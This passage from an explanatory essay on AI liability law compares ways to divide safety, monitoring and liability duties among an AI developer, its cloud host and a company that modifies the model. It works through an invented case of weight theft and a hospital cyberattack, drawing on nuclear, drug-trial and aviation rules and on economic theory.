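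| Basalt substantially modified the model without Alder's consent, then sold it | Basalt |
| Basalt only rented Alder the machines | Alder; Basalt only if its hosting was a defective component |

If several companies are liable for the same damage, the Directive makes each of them liable for all of it. The rule varies among American states. Suppose a court awards a person $1 million for medical bills and lost earnings and another $1 million for pain. It finds Alder 80% responsible and Basalt 20%, but Alder is bankrupt. Under the Directive, Basalt would owe the full $2 million if national law compensates pain. In a Florida negligence case, it would owe only its own share, $400,000. In a California negligence case, it would owe $1.2 million, which is all of the financial loss and a fifth of the award for pain.

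Claims outside the Directive depend on each country's ordinary law of negligence. In 2022 the European Commission proposed common rules of evidence for such claims, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025.

### Indemnities and caps

The partners can decide in their contracts who ultimately bears a loss. An indemnity is one company's promise to cover another's losses from a legal claim, and a liability cap limits what one company can recover from the other.

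In their standard contracts, OpenAI and Anthropic promise to defend business customers against claims that the model's output infringes copyright. Microsoft makes a similar promise to customers who keep its required safeguards switched on. These promises generally don't cover injuries. The developers also cap most of their liability to a business customer at what it paid them over the previous 12 months, and customers promise to cover certain claims that arise from their own use of the model.

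Suppose the building firm wins its $60,000 from Cobalt, which paid Alder $12,000 in fees last year. Even if Cobalt can show that Alder broke their contract, the cap limits what Cobalt can recover to $12,000, so Cobalt bears the other $48,000. The building firm never signed that contract, so if it had a valid claim against Alder, it could demand the whole $60,000. Alder could then try to recover the money from Cobalt under an indemnity, but the indemnity would be worth little if Cobalt were insolvent.

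The large partnerships have presumably negotiated their own versions of these terms, but Microsoft and OpenAI haven't announced which of them would pay if Adams's estate won. No agreement between them can reduce what the estate is entitled to claim.

Unlike outsiders, users accept terms of service that may limit damages or send disputes to private arbitration. Soelberg used ChatGPT, and the suit over his mother's death was the first against an AI company to allege harm to a third party, according to Axios. Garcia also argued that her son, as a minor, could disown any contract he had accepted.

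A developer's partner may not benefit from such terms either. Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed* reports that a federal judge in California refused to send ChatGPT users' claims against Microsoft to arbitration but dismissed their antitrust claim. The users had accused Microsoft of undermining OpenAI by forcing it to use only Microsoft's cloud.

Under the Product Liability Directive, a company can't use a contract to limit its liability to an injured person, even one who accepted its terms. The company that pays can still seek a contribution from the other liable companies. A manufacturer can give up that right against the maker of a software component, but the Directive provides for this only if the component's maker was a small company when it put the software on the market, so the provision doesn't cover OpenAI or Anthropic.

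## How should safety duties be divided between the partners?

A partnership contract can move the cost of an accident from one company to another without making the accident less likely. To prevent harm, a legislature has to decide which company must test the model, secure it and monitor how customers use it. Most proposals follow one of four designs: hold one company accountable for everything, assign each duty to the company best able to perform it, make the partners jointly responsible, or regulate a whole company or corporate group.

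A more serious case than the invoice fraud, involving the same invented companies, can show how these designs differ. Alder trains a model and Basalt hosts it. Cobalt modifies the model to refuse fewer questions about breaking into computers, and sells this version, also hosted by Basalt, to security firms. In March, an engineer at Basalt copies Alder's original weights and sells them to a criminal gang. In May, one of Cobalt's customers uses the modified version to shut down a hospital group's computers, and several patients die. Basalt's logs contain signs of both events, but nobody reads them in time.

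### Who can prevent the harm most cheaply

In the earlier safety test example, neither partner had a financial reason to run the test because the harm fell on outsiders. Liability turns that harm into a cost for whichever company has to pay. The American legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that this cost should fall on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that can prevent the accident at the lowest cost.

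Suppose watching the logs would prevent expected harm of 8. It would cost Basalt 2, because the logs are already on its machines, and Alder 10, because Alder would first have to copy and store them. If Basalt is liable, it spends 2 to avoid a loss of 8. If Alder is liable, it won't spend 10 to avoid the same loss, but it can pay Basalt to watch the logs. At a price of 5, Alder saves 3 and Basalt earns 3.

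Coase argued in *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960) that if bargaining costs nothing, the party that can do the work more cheaply will do it, whichever party is liable. The law then determines only who pays for it. In this example the deal is worth 6 in total, so it falls through if negotiating it and checking that Basalt keeps its word would cost more than 6.

Partners that have already negotiated contracts worth billions of dollars can add a clause about logs with little extra work. Checking that a partner complies is harder. Alder can't easily tell whether Basalt's staff read the suspicious prompts carefully or just clicked through them, and a developer with three hosts has to check all three. A developer that depends on its partner for chips may also get poor terms.

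The calculation should include the cost of monitoring to customers. If monitoring drove away business worth 7 to Basalt, its total cost would be 9, and it would no longer be worthwhile.

### One accountable company

Nuclear law puts nearly all liability on one company. Under the International Atomic Energy Agency's (IAEA) *Consolidated Text of the Vienna Convention on Civil Liability for Nuclear Damage* (1997), the operator of a nuclear site is liable for an accident there even if it took every care, and with few exceptions nobody else is. The operator must carry insurance, and if that falls short, the state pays the remaining claims up to a limit. The IAEA's guide to the treaty, *The 1997 Vienna Convention on Civil Liability for Nuclear Damage*, gives two reasons for this arrangement. Victims and courts avoid a long argument about which supplier was at fault. Suppliers also don't each have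 to insure against the same accident, so insurers can put all the cover they can offer behind the operator.

Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, proposes something similar for AI. Developers of frontier models would be strictly and exclusively liable, up to a limit, for events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. They would have to buy insurance, and Trout expects the insurers to study the risks, monitor developers and advise them on prevention. He presents this as a way to support regulation, not replace it.

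The nuclear precedent supports making one company liable, but it doesn't clearly support choosing the developer. Nuclear law holds the operator liable, meaning whoever the state designates to run the site, while the firm that designed the reactor normally pays nothing. In the invented case, Basalt runs the site and Alder resembles the designer. Alder's control over how the model behaves is still a good argument for choosing it, but that argument doesn't come from nuclear law. The comparison is also imperfect because a reactor has one site, while a model may run on three clouds at once.

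If Alder were the operator under the convention, it would have to pay for whatever damage the gang did with the weights. An operator remains liable for material that came from its site until another operator takes charge of it, and a thief isn't an operator. The IAEA's guide adds that a third party's act is no defence, even if nobody could have foreseen it. Alder could recover the money from Basalt only if their contract provided for it. It could also pursue the engineer, who presumably couldn't pay. The convention excuses damage directly due to armed conflict or hostilities, so Alder might have a defence if the thief worked for a foreign government.

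Alder would pay for the hospital attack too, unless Cobalt had taken over the liability. The convention lets one operator assume another's liability in a written contract, but Cobalt would first need the state to recognise it as an operator, and it would need insurance.

The obvious objection is that Alder had no authority over Basalt's staff. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* argues that putting the full burden on any one party makes it liable for things it doesn't know about and can't control. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) similarly argues that being listed as the owner of an AI system shouldn't by itself make a company responsible for layers of the system it can't control. Coase would answer that Alder can pay Basalt for better security, but that works only if Basalt will sell it and Alder can check it. Amazon, for example, doesn't let developers into the accounts where their models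 run on Bedrock.

A nuclear accident is also easier to recognise than an AI accident. Nuclear damage has to involve radiation, which instruments can detect. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) warns that people may disagree about what counts as an "AI incident" for insurance. If the hospital's attacker got half the plan from Cobalt's model and the rest from a website, an insurer would have a strong incentive to blame the website.

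### Duties matched to ability

Only Basalt could have stopped its own engineer. Cobalt knew what it had changed in the model, and Alder could have made the original harder to misuse. The second design gives each company duties that fit its abilities, much as Calabresi would. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) argues for this approach from experience with software, where some providers have left users to manage risks they had little control over. *Never compromise with vulnerabilities* (2025), a survey of AI governance, recommends a table naming who is in charge of each of nine jobs, including validation, approval for release, running the system, responding to incidents and telling regulators. *Law at the Speed of AI* proposes a public register of which company holds each layer, from the computing to the records of what the system did.

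Dividing duties by ability is difficult because a company can change what it is able to do. Basalt could encrypt its logs so that none of its staff can read them, advertise this as a privacy feature, and argue that it no longer has a duty to look for attacks. Many honest customers want that feature, so a regulator couldn't assume bad faith. The boundaries between companies are also unclear. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) observes that the maker and the user of a single-purpose system often build it together and can foresee most of its harms. A general-purpose model passes through more companies, and its developer is further removed from the eventual harm.

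#### Drug trials

US rules on drug trials avoid gaps in responsibility by first assigning duties to one company, the trial's sponsor. The sponsor selects the doctors who run the trial, monitors their work, and tells them and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) about new risks. According to the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, the sponsor can transfer any of its duties to a contract research organisation, but only in writing. The sponsor keeps any duty the document does not cover. The contractor must follow the rules for each duty it accepts, and the FDA can take the same action against it as against a sponsor.

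Under such a rule, if Alder's contract had given Basalt the job of monitoring the logs, a regulator could have penalised Basalt for not reading them. If the contract had said nothing, the duty would have stayed with Alder, and Alder's lawyers would have known this before they signed. This is the most useful part of the drug rules for cloud partnerships, because it settles who holds a duty that the contract doesn't mention. The rule doesn't guarantee good work. Outsourcing-Pharma's *Sponsors and CROs both have key role in quality; FDA* (2011) reports an FDA official's warning that sponsors get into trouble when the transfer is unclear, and adds that too little oversight during the work also causes problems.

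Doctors in a drug trial must immediately tell the sponsor about any serious harm to a patient, whether or not they think the drug caused it. A similar duty for cloud hosts to tell developers about incidents would help with a weakness in California's law, under which the developer's deadline for reporting an incident may never start if the host doesn't tell the developer about it.

The sponsor of a drug trial has more power over the people it works with than many AI developers do. It can stop sending the drug to a doctor who breaks the rules. If it decides to end a dangerous trial, it must do so within five working days and account for the remaining stock. Alder can't easily recall its weights from a partner with a long licence, and it may need that partner's chips. The drug rules also let a sponsor transfer every duty in a single sentence. Under a similar rule for AI, a rich developer could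 leave all its duties with a contractor that has few assets. A legislature could prevent this by letting companies transfer tasks but not the duty to withdraw a dangerous model.

#### Aircraft

Aviation rules are a better guide to Cobalt's part in the case. A type certificate is the Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) approval of an aircraft's design. The eCFR's *Certification Procedures for Products and Articles* requires the certificate holder to report certain failures and defects, such as an engine failure, within 24 hours of determining that they occurred. The eCFR's *Changes to Type Certificates* requires the holder to submit a design change on request if the FAA finds that an unsafe aircraft needs one, and to make the details available to everyone who operates that type.

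A company that makes a major change to another company's aircraft design needs a supplemental certificate. The FAA's *Supplemental Type Certificates* explains that the company must then report defects and correct unsafe designs itself. A change is minor only if it has no appreciable effect on the aircraft's weight, balance, strength, reliability or other qualities that matter for safe flight. The amount of work doesn't matter. By that standard, Cobalt made a major change because it altered what the model refuses to do, regardless of how little computing it used. The EU's one-third guideline probably wouldn't cover that change.

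Engineers can calculate how a heavier seat affects an aircraft's balance, but nobody has an equally dependable way to tell whether a week of fine-tuning has made a model dangerous. Aviation rules are also a poor guide to misuse, because a certificate holder doesn't have to report a failure if it determines that improper use caused it. In AI, the same exception could excuse Cobalt from reporting the hospital attack. The rules don't help much with theft either, since a stolen aircraft design is of little use without a factory, whereas the gang needs only some chips to run a stolen model.

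*Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) considers aviation, drug and nuclear regulators as models for requiring AI developers to get approval. It notes that the FAA approves a design separately from the manufacture of copies. For a cloud partnership, that could mean one approval for Alder's model and another for Basalt to run it, with the second depending on how well Basalt protects the weights and keeps its logs. No American law requires either approval today.

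### Joint responsibility

The third design makes the partners jointly responsible. The EU's Product Liability Directive already does this for companies liable for the same damage, and the Vienna Convention does it for operators when nobody can reasonably separate the damage each one caused. A joint safety duty would go further by letting a regulator penalise either partner for a missing precaution before anyone is hurt.

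The best argument for this design comes from the economist Steven Shavell's paper *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), which analyses companies too poor to pay for the harm they cause. Suppose Alder's model has a 1% chance of causing $500 billion of harm, and Alder could remove the risk for $3 billion. The expected harm is $5 billion, so the precaution is worth taking. But if Alder is worth only $100 billion, it can't lose more than that. Its expected loss is $1 billion, so it declines to spend the $3 billion.

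Now suppose Basalt is jointly liable and can pay the remaining $400 billion. Its expected loss is then $4 billion, so it would gain by paying for the whole precaution itself. A rule that made Basalt pay only for its own share of the fault might not have this effect, because that share could be small or zero.

OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025 implied that the company was worth about $500 billion, just enough to cover the harm in the example, but its shares would probably be worth far less after a catastrophe involving its own model. Even a very large cloud company might not be able to raise $400 billion. Shavell's problem therefore applies to richer companies than the example suggests, though less severely.

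A cap on liability creates the same problem for a company that could afford to pay. The Vienna Convention lets a country limit an operator's liability to 300 million special drawing rights, an international unit of account, which the IAEA put at about $411 million in May 2020. Under that limit, Alder's expected loss from the 1% risk would be about $4 million, far too little to justify spending $3 billion. The Paris Convention, a separate nuclear treaty, has higher limits. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* lists at least €700 million from private insurance, €500 million from the national level and €300 million from other states. Together, these are still a tiny fraction of $500 billion.

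Trout's proposal has this weakness too, because it limits liability and protects the partner. Compulsory insurance would give victims some money, but an insurer that can lose only a small amount has little reason to demand expensive precautions. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) reports that insurance brokers generally expect existing policies to cover most or all AI losses seen so far, but treats catastrophic losses as a different matter.

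#### Half the loss, half the incentive

Joint responsibility can also weaken the incentive to take care. Bengt Holmstrom showed why in *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982), which is about people who share the results of their work when nobody can observe what each person did. Suppose a precaution costs 6 and prevents harm of 10. If Alder and Basalt each bear half of any loss, either company would have to spend 6 to save itself 5, so neither takes the precaution. Both would be better off if one took it and the other contributed to the cost, but each may doubt the quality of the other's work.

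Holmstrom found that no way of dividing the whole result among the members of such a team gives all of them the right incentive. Someone outside the team has to take the difference between the result and the members' shares. In this case, each company could pay the full loss of 10, one to the victims and the other to the state as a fine. Each could then avoid paying 10 by spending 6 on a precaution, but if both took the same precaution, they would spend 12 to prevent a loss of 10.

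A court could instead put the whole loss on the company that skipped the precaution, roughly as negligence law tries to do. This works when the court can find out which company skipped it. After the theft, Basalt's access records might show that it had let the engineer into systems he had no reason to use. The court would find it much harder to tell whether better testing by Alder or closer monitoring by Basalt would have prevented the hospital attack.

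Joint responsibility would give the victims of both events a company that can pay, but it could be very unfair to Cobalt. Cobalt had nothing to do with the stolen copy, yet a duty covering all three companies would make it answer for a data centre it may never have seen. To avoid this, the duty would need to cover only the companies that had a part in the task that failed.

### Regulating the whole company

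In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Carnegie Endowment, 2025), Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that frontier AI laws should apply to large developers instead of particular models. A law that covers only models trained with a lot of computing can miss a smaller model that matches their performance by spending longer on each answer. Other risks don't come from any one model, such as a spy stealing a company's valuable training method or the company failing to vet its staff.

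They compare developers with banks, where one lapse can make a safe financial product dangerous overnight. They consider drug law a poor model for AI because a pill usually stays as safe as it was when it left the factory. That criticism applies mainly to the approval of finished drugs. The sponsor of a drug trial has to keep monitoring throughout the trial, which is much closer to what a developer has to do.

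Their sample law would cover any company that spent more than $1 billion on developing general AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They leave open what a covered company would have to do, which could range from publishing information to undergoing constant inspections, as nuclear plants do. Among other things, they suggest regular reports on dangerous new capabilities, which would avoid arguments about whether an updated model counts as a new one.

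In the invented case, if Basalt spends more than $1 billion a year developing its own models, a regulator could examine how it guards everything in its data centres, including Alder's weights. If Basalt only rents out machines, the law doesn't apply to it, even though its engineer committed the theft. Cobalt is probably too small to be covered. The design would therefore do a good deal to improve security at Alder but possibly nothing to improve it at its partners.

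Ball and Ramakrishnan expect some developers to try to avoid the threshold by dividing their spending among several companies. They argue that courts and regulators can already treat related companies as one, for example by piercing the corporate veil, and that there are so few frontier developers that such a trick would be obvious. This argument is convincing for subsidiaries but less so for partners. If Alder and Basalt each spend $600 million on a shared model, neither reaches $1 billion, and neither has set up a sham company. A test based on common control would miss them because they are separate businesses. Ball and Ramakrishnan also mention "related entities acting in concert". New York's law already contains similar wording, which could probably cover both companies.

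Accounting rules could create another loophole. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) warns that developers could hide much of their work from regulators if they didn't have to count repeated computations and abandoned lines of development.

Ball and Ramakrishnan accept a more basic objection, that dangerous abilities may spread to companies far behind the frontier, and say they have no very good answer to it. This could happen through theft, since a gang that stole a frontier model would have it without spending anything on research.

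A related proposal in Lawfare would require all frontier developers to follow the rules of a self-regulatory body. The rules would have the force of law, and members could appeal to a government supervisor and then to a federal court. The article reports that the US executive branch is considering such a body and discusses the criticism that the industry would capture it. The large cloud companies would be members because they train their own models, so they could help write the rules for developers that depend on them.

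Ball has separately proposed a scheme that would change the outcome of the hospital case. According to *Liability for misuse of models*, private bodies authorised by the government would certify developers that chose to take part, and certified developers would be protected from tort claims over their customers' misuse of a model. If Alder were certified, the patients' families would have to rely on claims against the attacker, Cobalt or possibly Basalt. The protection might encourage Alder to join and meet the certifier's standards. Once certified, though, it would have less financial reason to exceed them.

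### Weighing the designs

| Design | Duplicated work | Likely gap | Easiest way to evade it |
|---|---|---|---|
| One accountable company | Little | Work that only a partner can do | Make a company with few assets the accountable one |
| Duties matched to ability | Little | Tasks that every company says it can't perform | Give up access to the information |
| Joint responsibility | Most | Tasks that each partner leaves to the other | Make a close partnership look like an ordinary supply contract |
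| Regulating the whole company | Some | Hosts and modifiers that spend little on developing models | Divide the spending among separate companies |

It can be worthwhile for both partners to test the same model. Suppose Alder's and Basalt's tests would each find 80% of its dangerous flaws. If the two sets of tests are independent, together they would find 96%. If Basalt repeats Alder's tests, the figure stays at 80%. Amazon's discovery about Claude Fable 5 suggests that a partner's tests can add something. It would make sense to require a second test only if the second company has to design its own.

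The designs also affect how much power a cloud company has over a developer. If Basalt expects to lose $4 billion from a risk in Alder's model, it will want to see Alder's test results and may ask for a veto over releases. Small biotechnology firms gave up more rights when they were short of money, and a developer in that position might have to agree. Basalt could then delay a competing model and claim it was doing so for safety. A veto could also make Alder less open about its results, as Aghion and Tirole's theory predicts.

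Making Alder solely accountable can also increase Basalt's power, because Alder would need Basalt to guard the weights and watch the logs, and Basalt could charge a high price for both. The statute could avoid this by requiring only that every host protect the weights it holds, keep usable records, and report thefts and signs of serious misuse to the developer and the regulator. Alder wouldn't have to buy these services from Basalt, and Basalt would get no say over Alder's releases. The statute would have to specify how far a host could encrypt its records, because otherwise Basalt could still encrypt them so heavily that it couldn't notice misuse.

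The drug-trial rule, under which the developer keeps every duty it hasn't transferred in writing, could cover most of the remaining tasks. The aviation rule could cover companies that modify a model. Basalt would then have had to control its engineer's access and report the theft, and Cobalt would have had to test its version before selling it. Alder would still have had to test the original and withdraw it if necessary. This combination leaves fewer gaps than any of the four designs alone, but it is more complicated, and no country has tried it for AI.

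It wouldn't solve Shavell's problem, because Alder would still gain by refusing to spend $3 billion on the precaution. Shavell argued in 1984 that safety regulation has an advantage over liability when a company can't pay for the harm it might cause. A regulator could order Alder to take the precaution, but it would have to know that the precaution existed and was worth the money. Alder would know much more about both than the regulator and would have a reason to exaggerate the cost.
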